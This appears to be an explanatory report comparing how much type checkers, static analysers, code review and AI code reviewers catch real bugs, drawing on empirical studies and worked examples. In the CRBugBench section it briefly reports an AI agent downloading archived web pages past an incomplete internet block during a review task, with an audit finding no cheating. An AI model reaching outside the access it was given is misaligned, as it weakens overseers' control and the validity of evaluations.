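# How much general programming tools reduce defects compared with dedicated assurance methods

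## The question, the tools and how defects are counted

A software defect, or bug, is a fault that makes a program behave other than its developers intended. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. Programmers keep defects down partly with general-purpose tools for everyday work, such as type systems, static analysers, code review and, more recently, AI coding assistants. Some projects also use dedicated assurance methods, whose sole purpose is to show that software is correct or safe. Examples include formal verification, fuzzing and checks built for a single program. The question is how much the general tools and the dedicated methods each reduce defects, and whether either lowers the risk that a mistake in developers' own code leads them to build a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues something other than what they intended.

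The question matters to people concerned with AI safety because a mistake in training code, such as a reversed sign in the formula that rewards a model, could in principle produce a harmful system that nobody wanted. A commenter on the 2015 forum post *Learning to get things right first time* suggested that promoting everyday programming tools is a low-effort safety measure if they prevent such mistakes. Otherwise, the effort is better spent elsewhere.

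### One faulty function

Suppose a programmer wants the mean of a list of scores after dropping the first few, because the early measurements are unreliable. The programmer writes this in Python:

```python
def late_mean(scores: list[int], skip: int) -> float:
    """Mean of the scores, leaving out the first `skip`."""
    kept = scores[skip:]
    return sum(kept) / len(scores)
```

The last line divides by the length of the wrong list. With the scores 4, 8 and 6 and one score to skip, the function should return 7 but returns about 4.67. This is a silent error because the function doesn't crash or give a warning. A second fault is that an empty list makes the function divide by zero and crash. Suppose also that a line elsewhere in the program passes in the text "1", read from a settings file, where the function needs the number 1.

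A type system is a set of rules about which operations a program may apply to which data. Here a type checker enforces the rules before the program runs. The first line declares that `skip` is a whole number, so the checker rejects the call with the text "1". It accepts the wrong division because the length of either list is a whole number, which is all the rules require. Python would have crashed on the bad call anyway. In JavaScript, by contrast, adding the number 3 to the text "0" causes no error and yields "30". Gao, Bird and Barr use this example in *To Type or Not to Type* to show what type declarations can expose.

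A static analyser searches code for likely defects without running it. Simple ones compare the code with a list of bad patterns, and stronger ones follow values from function to function. An analyser with a rule about division would warn that `len(scores)` may be zero. Unless it also examined the callers, it would give the same warning even if every caller ruled out empty lists. It would probably miss the wrong mean, because every mean divides a sum by the length of a list. Stronger analysers can still find defects that a person would struggle to find. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes how the company's analyser, Infer, found a possible crash in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by following a 61-step trace through several layers of procedures.

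In code review, a colleague reads the change before it is merged into the shared code. The reviewer can compare the description in the second line with the division in the last line and see that they disagree. Whether the reviewer notices depends on how attentive they are and how many other changes are waiting for review.

An AI coding assistant is a language model that suggests or writes code. It might have written the function correctly, or made the same mistake. It can also act as a reviewer if the programmer asks it to find faults in the finished function. Newer assistants, called agents, edit many files, run the tests and submit whole changes for approval.

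A fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs to provoke failures. It soon tries an empty list and reports the crash. It does not detect the wrong mean unless the programmer supplies a rule for checking each answer, such as that the mean may never fall below the smallest score kept. In the list above, the smallest score kept is 6, so an answer of 4.67 breaks the rule.

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. The programmer states, for instance, that for every list, and every `skip` from zero to one less than the list's length, the result equals the sum of the kept scores divided by their number. That statement is false of the function above, so every attempt at a proof fails. Once the programmer corrects the last line, a proof can cover all the inputs that the statement covers, including those no fuzzer would try. The statement excludes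 the empty list, so verifying any caller requires proving that its list is not empty. The guarantee still depends on a trusted computing base, the parts of the system that are assumed to be correct, typically the proof checker and often the compiler and the hardware.

### Right code for the wrong request

Now suppose the users wanted to drop the lowest scores, but the programmer misheard. The corrected function drops the earliest scores, which matches its description, so it can be proved correct against that description. This is a specification defect, a statement of what the system should do that does not match what people want. The wrong division was an implementation defect, code that does not do what its programmers had decided it should do. None of the automatic tools above has anything to compare a specification with, but a reviewer who has talked to the users might notice the mistake.

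*QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of verified software, treats the gap between a specification and what the user wants as a practical problem. Its example is a program that decides whether a string fits a pattern. To gain confidence in the specification, the survey suggests proving that the specification gives the right verdict on a few obvious cases ("aaab" should fit the pattern "any number of a's, then b"). It then connects the program to a separate formal theory of such patterns. Both steps make a mistake in the specification less likely, but neither can show that the user wanted pattern matching.

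The field uses these terms inconsistently. The German testing company imbus reproduces the standard glossary's definition of a defect, which is relative to "its requirements or specifications". Under that definition, a program that correctly implements a bad specification has no defects, though the specification itself may have one. ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* separates specification errors from coding errors by the stage of work at which they enter. Gao and colleagues use the label "SpecError" for a large class of JavaScript bugs that type checkers cannot detect, meaning failures to implement the specification. Most of these are implementation defects in the sense used above. A reader who takes the label to mean that the specification was wrong will greatly overestimate how many of the study's bugs proof could not catch.

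### Where the two groups run together

A strict type system is a small proof system. If programmers declare every type and allow no exceptions, a sound checker proves that no run of the program will put text where a number belongs. Rust, which Google has adopted for parts of Android, extends these checks to rules about memory. Proof assistants can express a full specification as a type. In the pattern-matching example of Ringer and colleagues, the type requires the function to return, for any pattern and any string, either a proof that they match or a proof that they don't, and code that fails to do so does not pass the type checker. TypeScript and Flow, two type systems for JavaScript, are looser. Both fall back on a wildcard type, "any", when they cannot infer a value's type, and the guarantee is lost wherever "any" appears.

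Analysers also have mixed origins. Infer grew out of academic research on program proof. When Facebook's engineers extended it to data races (two parts of a program accessing the same memory at once, with at least one writing to it), they planned to prove that code had none. Product teams needed help sooner, so the engineers dropped that goal and shipped a fast tool that reported likely races. A general AI model is even harder to classify, since the same model can complete a line of code, hunt for vulnerabilities or write a proof for a checker to verify. The division between general and dedicated tools therefore depends on what people adopt a tool to do, and the underlying mechanism may be the same in both.

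### What the measures count

Recall is the share of real defects that a tool or reviewer finds. The false-positive rate is the share of sound code that it wrongly flags. Many studies use a similar name for the share of warnings that are false, and the two figures can differ greatly. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 functions, 20 are faulty, and a tool flags 10 of the faulty ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Its recall is 50% and its false-positive rate is 10%, but about nine in ten of its warnings are false. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues, 2017) reports that two thirds of the positives from three Java analysers were false, meaning two thirds of their warnings.

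An analyser can easily raise its recall by flagging more code, so recall is not very informative without the false-positive rate. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) ran the analyser SpotBugs with every warning switched on. It located about 12% of a large set of small Java bugs but issued more than 200 million warnings. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) scored three analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code, half vulnerable and half fixed. They counted any relevant alert in the changed files as a detection. Newer releases of the analyser CodeQL had higher recall, but they also flagged the fixed code more often, by nearly the same amount. Across all the tools, the number of alerts distinguished vulnerable from fixed code about as well as random guessing.

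Calculating a detection rate also requires a total, and nobody knows how many defects a real program contains. Wagner and colleagues used the 769 defects that all their methods together found across five projects. By that count the analysers found 76%, review 20% and tests 4%. But 501 of the 585 defects the analysers found only made code harder to read or change. Of the defects that could crash the application, the analysers found 22%, review 35% and tests 43%. Review covered only one small project of the five. To get a firmer total, some researchers plant faults themselves, or collect bugs that developers later fixed and test whether a tool would have flagged them. Those totals include only the faults the researchers planted or the bugs developers fixed.

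Defect density is the number of defects per thousand or per million lines of code. ASTQB's definition covers defects "identified", so density falls if a team writes better code, but also if it stops looking for defects. An escaped defect is one that somebody finds only after the code was merged or released. A related ASTQB measure, the defect detection percentage, is the number of defects that one stage of testing finds, divided by that number plus all the defects anyone finds afterwards. Such figures are available only late. *DER*, a company's definition of its escape rate that DevelopSense reprints as a classroom exercise and does not endorse, notes that the number of escapes is always zero until the product ships. These figures also miss silent errors until somebody notices the wrong answer.

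### Finding 15% of bugs and having 15% fewer

In 2017 Gao and colleagues published one of the cleaner measurements in the field. They sampled 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects, went back to the code just before each fix, added type declarations by hand around the faulty lines, and ran two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript. Each reported an error on 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%. The experiment could not show that type checkers cut bugs by 15%.

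The researchers knew from the fix where each bug was and put their type declarations there, so the 15% holds for developers who declare types throughout their code and deal with every error the checker reports. How far real teams fall short of that can greatly change how much a tool reduces defects. Facebook's engineers first ran Infer overnight and assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to developers, who fixed almost none. When the engineers had the same analysis post its results as comments during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported.

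The sample also leaves out every bug that programmers caught before sharing their code. Gao and colleagues argue that 15% therefore understates the benefit of types. They are surely right about the benefit to programmers' time. It is less clear that the figure understates the reduction in defects that reach users, because tests and review would have stopped many of those early mistakes anyway.

People may also respond to having the tool by testing less or taking on harder projects. A separate comparison of JavaScript and TypeScript projects, also called *To Type or Not to Type*, found that bug fixes made up a larger share of commits in the TypeScript projects (0.206 against 0.126). This does not mean that types cause bugs, since the two groups of projects may differ in many ways, and a team that fixes more bugs may simply be more careful. But if types did reduce bugs by 15%, the reduction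 was not visible in these figures.

### Stacking the tools

Most teams use several of these tools at once. Take 100 defects and some invented rates. A type checker removes 15% of them and leaves 85. An analyser removes 5% of those, which leaves about 81, and review catches half of what remains. About 40 defects survive. (The first two rates are invented but not outlandish: 15% is the figure from Gao and colleagues, and *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* cites a study in which three analysers located 4.5% of bugs.)

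Now suppose that the same team skips the everyday tools and instead proves part of the program correct. Of the 100 defects, 60 violate the specification inside the part that the proof covers, and the team must remove all of them to complete the proof. That also leaves 40 defects, but in different places. After the everyday tools, the remaining defects are scattered through the whole program, as much in its most critical part as elsewhere. After the proof, they are all outside its scope, in the unverified code, the trusted computing base or the specification itself. If the proof covers the critical part, the partly proved program is much safer, even though both have 40 defects. The team could also combine the two methods, since everyday tools with the same success rates on the 40 defects outside the proof would leave about 16.

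The first calculation implicitly assumes that the tools' misses are independent, so that review catches half of the defects the checker and analyser missed, just as it would catch half of the original 100. If review would have found everything the other two find, they add nothing and 50 defects survive. If there is no overlap, about 31 survive. Wagner and colleagues saw both patterns in their small study with tools from around 2005. In the one project they reviewed, review found every type of defect that the analysers found. There was no overlap between the analysers and the tests.

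Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, work out the general rule. Let $\theta_A(i)$ be the probability that method A misses fault $i$, and $\theta_B(i)$ the same for method B. Even if the two methods miss any given fault independently of each other, the share of faults that both miss is, on average,

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

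Simple multiplication gives only the first term. If the same faults are hard for both methods, the covariance is positive and the pair does worse than multiplication predicts. If one method is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the pair does better. A single method used twice always does worse than predicted, unless all faults are equally hard for it, because the faults it misses the first time are likely to be the hard ones.

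They illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling, in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 tested it. In the second program the readers missed 44.0% of the faults on average and the testers 49.3%. Multiplying these rates gives 21.7% missed by both, but the fault-by-fault calculation gives 17.9%. One fault got past 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers, and another got past 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers. For two rounds of code reading, multiplication gives 19.4% and the fault-by-fault calculation 25.3%. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, and the two estimates for reading plus testing nearly agreed, at 19.4% by multiplication and 19.9% fault by fault. No student did both jobs, so the combined figures are calculated rather than observed, but they favour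 adding a different kind of check over repeating the same one.

### More code, more defects

All of this assumes a fixed amount of code, but AI assistants change that amount. The total number of defects is the amount of code times the defect density. If an assistant raises output by 50% and lowers density by 20% (invented figures again), total defects rise by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). Density would have to fall by a third to keep the total level.

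The measured increases in output are large, at least at first. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not. Lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a static analyser rose by 30% and remained elevated. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to coding agents. In projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, lines added rose by 77% and warnings by 18%.

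Dividing one of those figures by the other does not give a defect density, because lines added measures a month's new code, the warnings cover the whole project, and a warning is not a defect. Agarwal and colleagues also adjust for project size, so growth alone is unlikely to explain all of the extra warnings. In projects that already used an AI editor, output hardly changed when agents arrived, but warnings still rose by an estimated 19%, with a margin of error that included zero. The evidence on security is mixed. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) notes that some controlled studies find no significant increase in vulnerabilities when programmers use AI.

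Greater code volume also weakens the other layers. *A Few Pages of Markdown* cites work in which AI-assisted code needed more rework to meet a project's standards. That rework fell disproportionately on experienced core developers, who are often the people a project relies on for review. In the invented example, if the assistant raises the number of defects from 100 to 120, the type checker and the analyser scale with the code and leave about 97. If the reviewers can read only as much code as before, they now cover two thirds of it and catch a third of the remaining defects instead of half. About 65 defects then get through, compared with 40 before, even though the code is written with fewer defects per line.

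## Static analysers and type checkers tested on known bugs

The stacking calculations above used mostly invented rates. To measure a real rate, researchers usually run the tool on code as it stood just before developers fixed each known bug and count how many of the bugs it catches, as Gao and colleagues did with JavaScript.

Tools can instead be tested on planted bugs, but this tends to make them look more effective than they are. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp and colleagues (2022) point out that planted bugs are usually small changes to a single instruction, such as making it read one place past the end of an array, and are relatively easy to spot.

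### What counts as a hit

An analyser may print hundreds of warnings about a file, and researchers have to decide whether any of them refers to the known bug. Some read every candidate by hand. Others require a warning on the faulty line, or accept any warning in a file that the fix changed. Because this choice matters, *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors* tested five Java tools on 102 null-pointer crashes and used four methods to decide what each tool had found.

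The loosest rule can be badly misleading. Tang and colleagues tested CodeQL on two pairs of vulnerable and repaired versions of HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic over several servers. One pair was from 2019 and the other from 2023. Under the loosest rule, the 2021 release of CodeQL got a perfect score on the 2019 pair, because it raised alerts on the vulnerable version and none on the repaired one. It scored zero on the 2023 pair, which made the tool look out of date. But the 2019 alerts were in `proto_htx.c`, and the developers had made their repair in `mux_h2.c`. If only alerts in the repaired file count, the 2019 score is zero too.

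The 2024 release flagged both versions of the 2023 pair, with the same warning about the same line, which had moved from line 57 to line 64. The repair rejected requests with an empty length header and left that line unchanged. The 2026 release flagged only the repaired version and scored zero again. The changes between releases, including the apparent improvement in 2024, were unrelated to the vulnerability.

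### Seven configurations on 20,000 snapshots

The HAProxy pairs are part of the collection of 20,000 snapshots described earlier. Tang and colleagues drew the collection from 1,116 open-source projects, with 1,000 vulnerable and 1,000 fixed snapshots for each year from 2016 to 2025. They ran seven analyser configurations on it: three releases each of CodeQL and Infer, and one set-up of Semgrep, which mainly matches patterns in source code. They counted a snapshot as flagged if it had at least one relevant alert in the changed files.

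They used two main measures. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged snapshots that really are vulnerable:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both are high. Here, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable snapshot has more alerts than a randomly chosen fixed one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

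| Configuration | Vulnerable snapshots flagged | Fixed snapshots flagged | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% | 0.123 | 0.498 |
| CodeQL 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% | 0.208 | 0.501 |
| CodeQL 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% | 0.292 | 0.497 |
| Infer 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.066 | 0.499 |
| Infer 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% | 0.177 | 0.526 |
| Infer 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 0.145 | 0.498 |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 0.478 | 0.495 |
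| *A coin toss* | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| *Flagging everything* | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.500 |

The last two rows are calculated, and they show why F1 is a poor measure on this collection. Half the snapshots are vulnerable, so a tool that flags snapshots at random has a precision of about 0.5, and its F1 depends only on how many it flags. Flagging by coin toss would have scored a higher F1 than all seven configurations, and flagging every snapshot would have scored higher still.

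CodeQL's F1 more than doubled between the 2021 and 2026 releases because the later one flagged 1,356 more vulnerable snapshots, though it also flagged 1,376 more fixed ones. Semgrep had the highest F1 largely because of one rule, which warns about any call to `memset`, a standard C function that fills a block of memory. That rule produced 63% of Semgrep's alerts and flagged 3,837 vulnerable snapshots and 3,932 fixed ones.

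This comparison is demanding because a vulnerable file and its repaired version may differ by only a few lines. It is still the right test of whether a tool found the bug, because if an alert remains after the repair, either it concerned something else or the tool failed to account for the repair. The difference between the two percentage columns therefore roughly estimates how often a tool raised an alert because of the vulnerability. For six of the seven configurations, this difference is within 1.5 percentage points of zero.

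The exception is the 2024 release of Infer, with a gap of 5 points. This gap is hard to interpret because the 2026 release shows none. The researchers also inspected 620 Infer alerts by hand in the projects where scores had dropped most, and only 2 fell on a line that the repair had changed. In two of those projects, only the 2024 release could read the source code.

Some of the near-chance result comes from the scoring. In 11 of the 20 Semgrep pairs that the researchers inspected, the test scored different files in the vulnerable and fixed versions. One pair came from MilkyTracker, a music program whose code deleted an object and then used it four lines later. The test scored another file, so the result doesn't show whether Semgrep would have caught this textbook error. The researchers chose these pairs because they were extreme, and the problem may be much rarer elsewhere. Even if the scoring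 missed half of all true detections, correcting it would only double the gaps, most of which are zero.

The scoring also erred in the tools' favour. Semgrep raised eight alerts about the use of already freed memory in libxml2, a C library for reading XML files, because the code has a variable called `delete`, which is the command for freeing memory in C++. The scoring counted those alerts, together with 17 about `memset`, as a correct detection, although the recorded fix was in a different file.

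A tool that reports no warnings may not have processed the code properly. Every Semgrep run reported success, but in 79% of cases the log recorded parsing problems or rules that timed out. With the 2021 release of Infer, more than 5,000 runs initially captured no source code, and nearly all of these still ended up as valid results. A team should do better than this if it configures an analyser carefully for its own project, but may not if it just installs one and checks only that the run reported success.

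Tang and colleagues mainly studied whether analysers get worse as code changes. When they compared the same projects in earlier and later years, the F1 of CodeQL's 2024 release was lower on the later code at every interval, by 0.03 after one year and 0.16 after nine. Two of the Infer releases scored higher on the later code at every interval. F1 here mostly follows the number of alerts, so these trends are weak evidence that the analysers got better or worse at finding bugs.

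### How many bugs analysers miss, and why

Earlier studies agree that analysers miss most real bugs, though they disagree about how many. Habib and Pradel (2018), in *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, ran three widely used analysers on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects and checked each apparent detection by hand. Together, the tools found 4.5% of the bugs, or about 27. Each tool mostly found different bugs, so adding a second tool increased the number found.

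Tests on vulnerabilities give higher detection rates. Tang and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that the C analysers tested by Lipp and colleagues missed 47% to 80% of 192 real vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues found that seven Java security analysers together missed 70.9%, and Bennett and colleagues measured detection rates of 11.2% to 26.5% for individual tools. Vulnerabilities are probably easier for analysers to detect than ordinary bugs because many follow a few well-known patterns that toolmakers have written rules for. You also can't tell from a miss rate alone how many of the detections were coincidences like those in HAProxy. For ordinary bugs, the 4.5% figure is the most trustworthy of these because people checked whether each warning really concerned the bug.

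The analysers missed defects mainly because they had no rules for them. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024) note in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* that most of the defects missed in earlier studies either fell outside every existing rule or were specific to the program's purpose. For example, an analyser has no rule for checking that the mean of late scores is calculated by dividing by the number of late scores.

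An analyser's existing rules can also fail. Cui and colleagues studied 350 complaints that the developers of three Java analysers had confirmed and fixed. About 29% came from features of the language or its libraries that the analyser did not handle, and in 6% the rule itself was badly designed. False alarms accounted for 270 of the complaints and missed bugs for 80. These counts do not show which failure is more common, because users see every false alarm but learn of a missed bug only when somebody finds it another way.

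Adding a rule to an analyser may not be enough for it to catch a bug. Nagios, a program that monitors computer networks, had a fault that CodeQL missed in all three releases. If a request contained no space, as in `#help`, Nagios passed an empty pointer to a function that would try to read from it. Tang and colleagues copied the functions into a small test program and ran an additional CodeQL query for empty pointers. The query flagged their control example but none of the original functions. CodeQL's library assumes that a pointer received from elsewhere is valid, so the query could not connect the caller's mistake with the function that would crash.

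Papers that introduce new analysers also give little evidence of how many bugs the tools would find in practice. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 246 security analysers from the research literature up to 2024. Together the tools cover 161 classes of weakness, but most concentrate on a few familiar ones, such as memory errors and injection flaws (where an attacker's input ends up running as a command). The toolmakers mostly tested their tools on small benchmarks of their own. Hermann and colleagues also conclude that the vulnerabilities these tools detect are rarely exploitable, but they read the papers and did not run the tools, so that conclusion depends on what the toolmakers tested and chose to report.

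All these tests measure analysers as they are. Mehrpour and LaToza estimated how good they could become, in a 2022 study summarised in Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023). They took problems that human reviewers had found and tried to restate each as a rule that a program could check. They estimated that analysers might be able to detect up to three quarters of all bugs. That is far more than 4.5%, but hindsight accounts for some of the difference, because it is much easier to write a rule for a mistake that somebody has already found. Many such rules would also apply to only one project, so a team that writes them is building its own dedicated checks, even if it runs them in a general-purpose analyser.

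### Type checkers on JavaScript and Python bugs

A type checker has an advantage because type declarations record some of what the programmer meant. Gao and colleagues added the declarations themselves and found that type checking would have prevented 60 of 400 JavaScript bugs, or 15%, with a margin of sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. The result also involved some judgement. When the raters compared their verdicts on 80 of the bugs, they were unanimous on 138 of 160 decisions about whether a particular checker would have prevented a bug (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2016, *Case Study*).

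The Python evidence covers a single kind of bug. In *The Power of Types*, Chen, Hernández López and colleagues (2024) collected about 2,300 real cases of variable misuse, where a programmer writes one variable's name in place of another's. The faulty `late_mean` function, for example, uses `scores` where it should use `kept`. They ran pytype, a checker that tries to infer types, on the code without type declarations. It reported an error on the faulty line in 4.95% of cases, and most of those errors were elementary, such as using a name before giving it a value.

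Chen and colleagues then took 200 faulty and 200 correct functions and declared every type by hand. Pytype caught 15% of the faults, up from 1.5% (three bugs) on the same functions without the declarations, and mypy, another checker, caught 18%. The 15% is not directly comparable with the 4.95%, which comes from a different and much larger sample. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which mypy caught around 15% of bugs in annotated Python programs.

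False alarms were rare in the annotated code. Judging from the precision figures, pytype wrongly flagged 3 of the 200 correct functions and mypy 5, a far better ratio than that of any analyser on the C and C++ snapshots. This is partly due to how the researchers prepared the code. They wrote the declarations on the repaired version, adjusted them to minimise the checker's warnings, and only then put the bug back. Programmers writing new code can't do this because they have no repaired version to work from.

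Pytype also caught a larger share of planted bugs than of real ones. Without type declarations, it found 15% and 20% of the variable misuses in two artificial collections, three to four times its rate on real ones.

Most Python code is far from fully annotated. *Type Hints in Python Libraries and Frameworks* (Magalhães, Petrillo and Montandon, 2026) examined 152 popular libraries and frameworks. Although 91% had used type declarations somewhere, half of the libraries declared types for no more than 13.6% of their variables, parameters and return values. Pyright, a third checker, could infer a type for most of the rest. But an inferred type describes what the code does, including its mistakes, and pytype's three bugs out of 200 suggest that checking inferred types can catch very few bugs. The 15% to 18% is a best case for Python, and a typical project today probably gets much less.

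### What remains in TypeScript projects

Bugs in projects that already use types also help show what types prevent. In *From Logic to Toolchains*, Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026) classified 633 bugs from 16 popular TypeScript projects, about 40 from each. (A different Tang led the analyser study.) The largest group, 172 bugs, involved build tools and configuration. Another 88 came from misusing a library or other programming interface, 76 from the user interface and 75 from types.

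Two of the 16 projects contributed 72 of the 172 configuration faults, and without those two projects their share falls from 27% to 18%. The type errors are more informative because each got into the code even though the project had a type checker. The researchers attribute them to missing declarations, forced conversions from one type to another, and the wildcard type "any". Programmers often use these shortcuts for convenience or to work with libraries that have no types. A project that adopts a type system may therefore still have code that is not fully typed.

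*From Logic to Toolchains* also compares these bugs with an older study of JavaScript. Type errors make up about 12% of the TypeScript bugs, while up to 33% of the bugs in the older study were related to types. Part of the difference arises because the older study had no categories for build tools or faults in test code. Without those two categories, type errors make up 19% of the TypeScript bugs.

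### Bugs that never reached the repository

Every test of this kind uses bugs from a project's recorded history, so it leaves out mistakes that programmers caught before committing their code. The effect of this omission depends on which tools the project was already using.

In a project that never used a type checker, something else stopped those early mistakes, so they would not have reached users either way. By this reasoning, the 15% figure for JavaScript does not understate the effect on bugs that get through, unless adding types also changes how people work, for instance by making it safer to reorganise old code.

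Now suppose the project was already running the tool under test and fixing what it flagged. The tool has then removed its own successes from the record, and the test sees only its failures. Let $r$ be the tool's true recall and $s$ the share of bugs written in projects that already used it this way. The recall that the test measures is

$$m = \frac{r(1-s)}{1-rs}.$$

Habib and Pradel measured a recall of 4.5%. If half of the bugs arose in projects that already acted on these analysers' warnings, the true recall would be 8.6%. If 90% did, it would be 32%. The bias can therefore be very large, but only if nearly all the projects had been acting on the warnings. At moderate levels of use, the analysers still miss more than nine bugs in ten.

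The TypeScript projects allow a rough check on the figure for type checkers, because their code had already been type-checked. In the older JavaScript study, at most 33 bugs in 100 were related to types and 67 were not. The TypeScript sample, leaving out build tools and test code, had 75 type errors and 329 other bugs, or about 15 type errors for every 67 others. If the number of other bugs stayed the same, type checking removed about 18 of the original 100 bugs. That is close to the 15% that Gao and colleagues measured directly, but some of the agreement is probably luck, because the 33 is an upper estimate and web programming changed a great deal between the two samples in ways unrelated to types.

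A second gap in the record, the bugs nobody has noticed, probably makes the tools look better than they are. A type error often crashes the program, so people find and fix it, whereas a wrong average can go unnoticed in a report for years. If most undiscovered bugs are silent errors like this, type checkers would catch a smaller share of them than of the bugs in these samples. The effect may be weaker in JavaScript, where some type errors are also silent.

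People wrote most of the code in these samples, and AI agents may make a different mix of mistakes. The tests also weight every bug equally, but for AI safety a few mistakes matter far more than the average. The standard example is a reversed sign in a reward formula. This is a wrong-operator bug, and such bugs account for only about 2% of the one-statement fixes in *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, so a tool could miss all of them and lose very little recall. An ordinary type checker would very likely miss a reversed sign, since a reward and its negative are both numbers. An analyser could catch it only if somebody had written a rule about which sign the formula should use.

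## AI code reviewers tested on known bugs

Unlike a static analyser, an AI reviewer doesn't need a rule for each kind of mistake, so it might catch many of the bugs that analysers miss. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 93% had already seen an AI bot comment on a change they were reviewing. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how many real bugs AI reviewers find, to help determine whether a company could let AI both write and review its code with little or no human supervision.

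### How CRBugBench works

The CRBugBench benchmark contains two kinds of bug from popular open-source projects. Human reviewers caught the first kind before merging the change. To find these bugs, the researchers collected 1.4 million review threads, filtered and sampled them, and used a language model to discard comments that were not about bugs, such as those on style or naming.

The second kind of bug got past the human reviewers, and somebody reported and fixed it later. To find the change that had introduced each bug, the researchers ran `git blame` on the lines that the fix had altered or deleted. This command shows which earlier change last touched each line. It can point to the wrong change, such as one that only reorganised the code, so a model checked each match and rejected more than a third.

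The final benchmark has 500 bugs of each kind, from 98 projects. The researchers inspected 40 bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real and detectable from the available context.

In each task, the AI agent received the project as it stood before the change, the change itself and the author's description of the change. The researchers deleted the project's later history and did not tell the agent that there was a bug. The agent could search and run the code, and it listed its findings in order of severity. Three models from different companies compared each finding with the original human report of the bug, and the majority decided whether the two matched. On a sample of 40 reviews, these verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own.

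### Recall on public and private code

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the agent named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of tasks, compared with 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier. Each review with Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Yang and colleagues tested the models available in July 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

| Model | Bugs that humans caught: named in top five comments | Bugs that humans missed: named in top five comments | All bugs: named in first comment | Comments per review |
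|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42.3% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 38.8% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36.2% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 36.6% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 29.9% | 3.1 |

The 64.2% figure is the most useful for a team that already reviews its code, because human reviewers had missed those bugs. It is far higher than the 4.5% of Java bugs that three analysers found. The two sets of bugs differ, and models helped select the bugs in CRBugBench, which may favour bugs that models can detect more easily. But selection is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

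Yang and colleagues also calculate that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, against 50% for humans alone. The human figure is 50% because they drew half the benchmark's bugs from those that reviewers had caught. The 82.1% is that half plus the 64.2% of the other half that the agent caught. Neither figure measures the share of all bugs that human reviewers catch.

The researchers built another 800 tasks from two very large private repositories at one company, and recall on these was up to 25.5% lower (apparently percentage points). One possible reason is that the models may have seen some of the public bugs and fixes in training, since these have been online for years. Deleting the project's later history does not remove what a model learned in training. The block on internet access was also incomplete. In one task, Opus 5 downloaded about 25 archived web pages,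 though an AI-assisted audit found no cheating.

The private bugs were also harder. Only 22.8% were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The rest could come from memorised fixes, unfamiliar company-specific code or both. Newer models also did better on the private code, so memorisation can't account for all the progress.

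### Which bugs the agents miss

Yang and colleagues used a regression to separate the factors that make a bug hard to find. Visibility had the largest effect. A bug that was visible in the changed lines had 2.6 times the odds of being found, so an agent that caught half of the less visible bugs would catch about 72% of otherwise similar visible ones. Agents were less likely to find bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. They were also worse at finding new bugs in changes meant to fix old ones, perhaps because they mainly checked whether the fix worked. They found severe bugs more easily than minor ones. The size of the whole project made no clear difference.

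Across six leading models, agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only 8% of their steps.

The models missed some bugs because they took the author's comments or code as correct. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the code comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did not implement it, and every model approved the change. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Like the Selenium change, the faulty `late_mean` function has a correct description and wrong code. A model would very probably catch the error in a two-line function, but might miss it in a change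 of several hundred lines.

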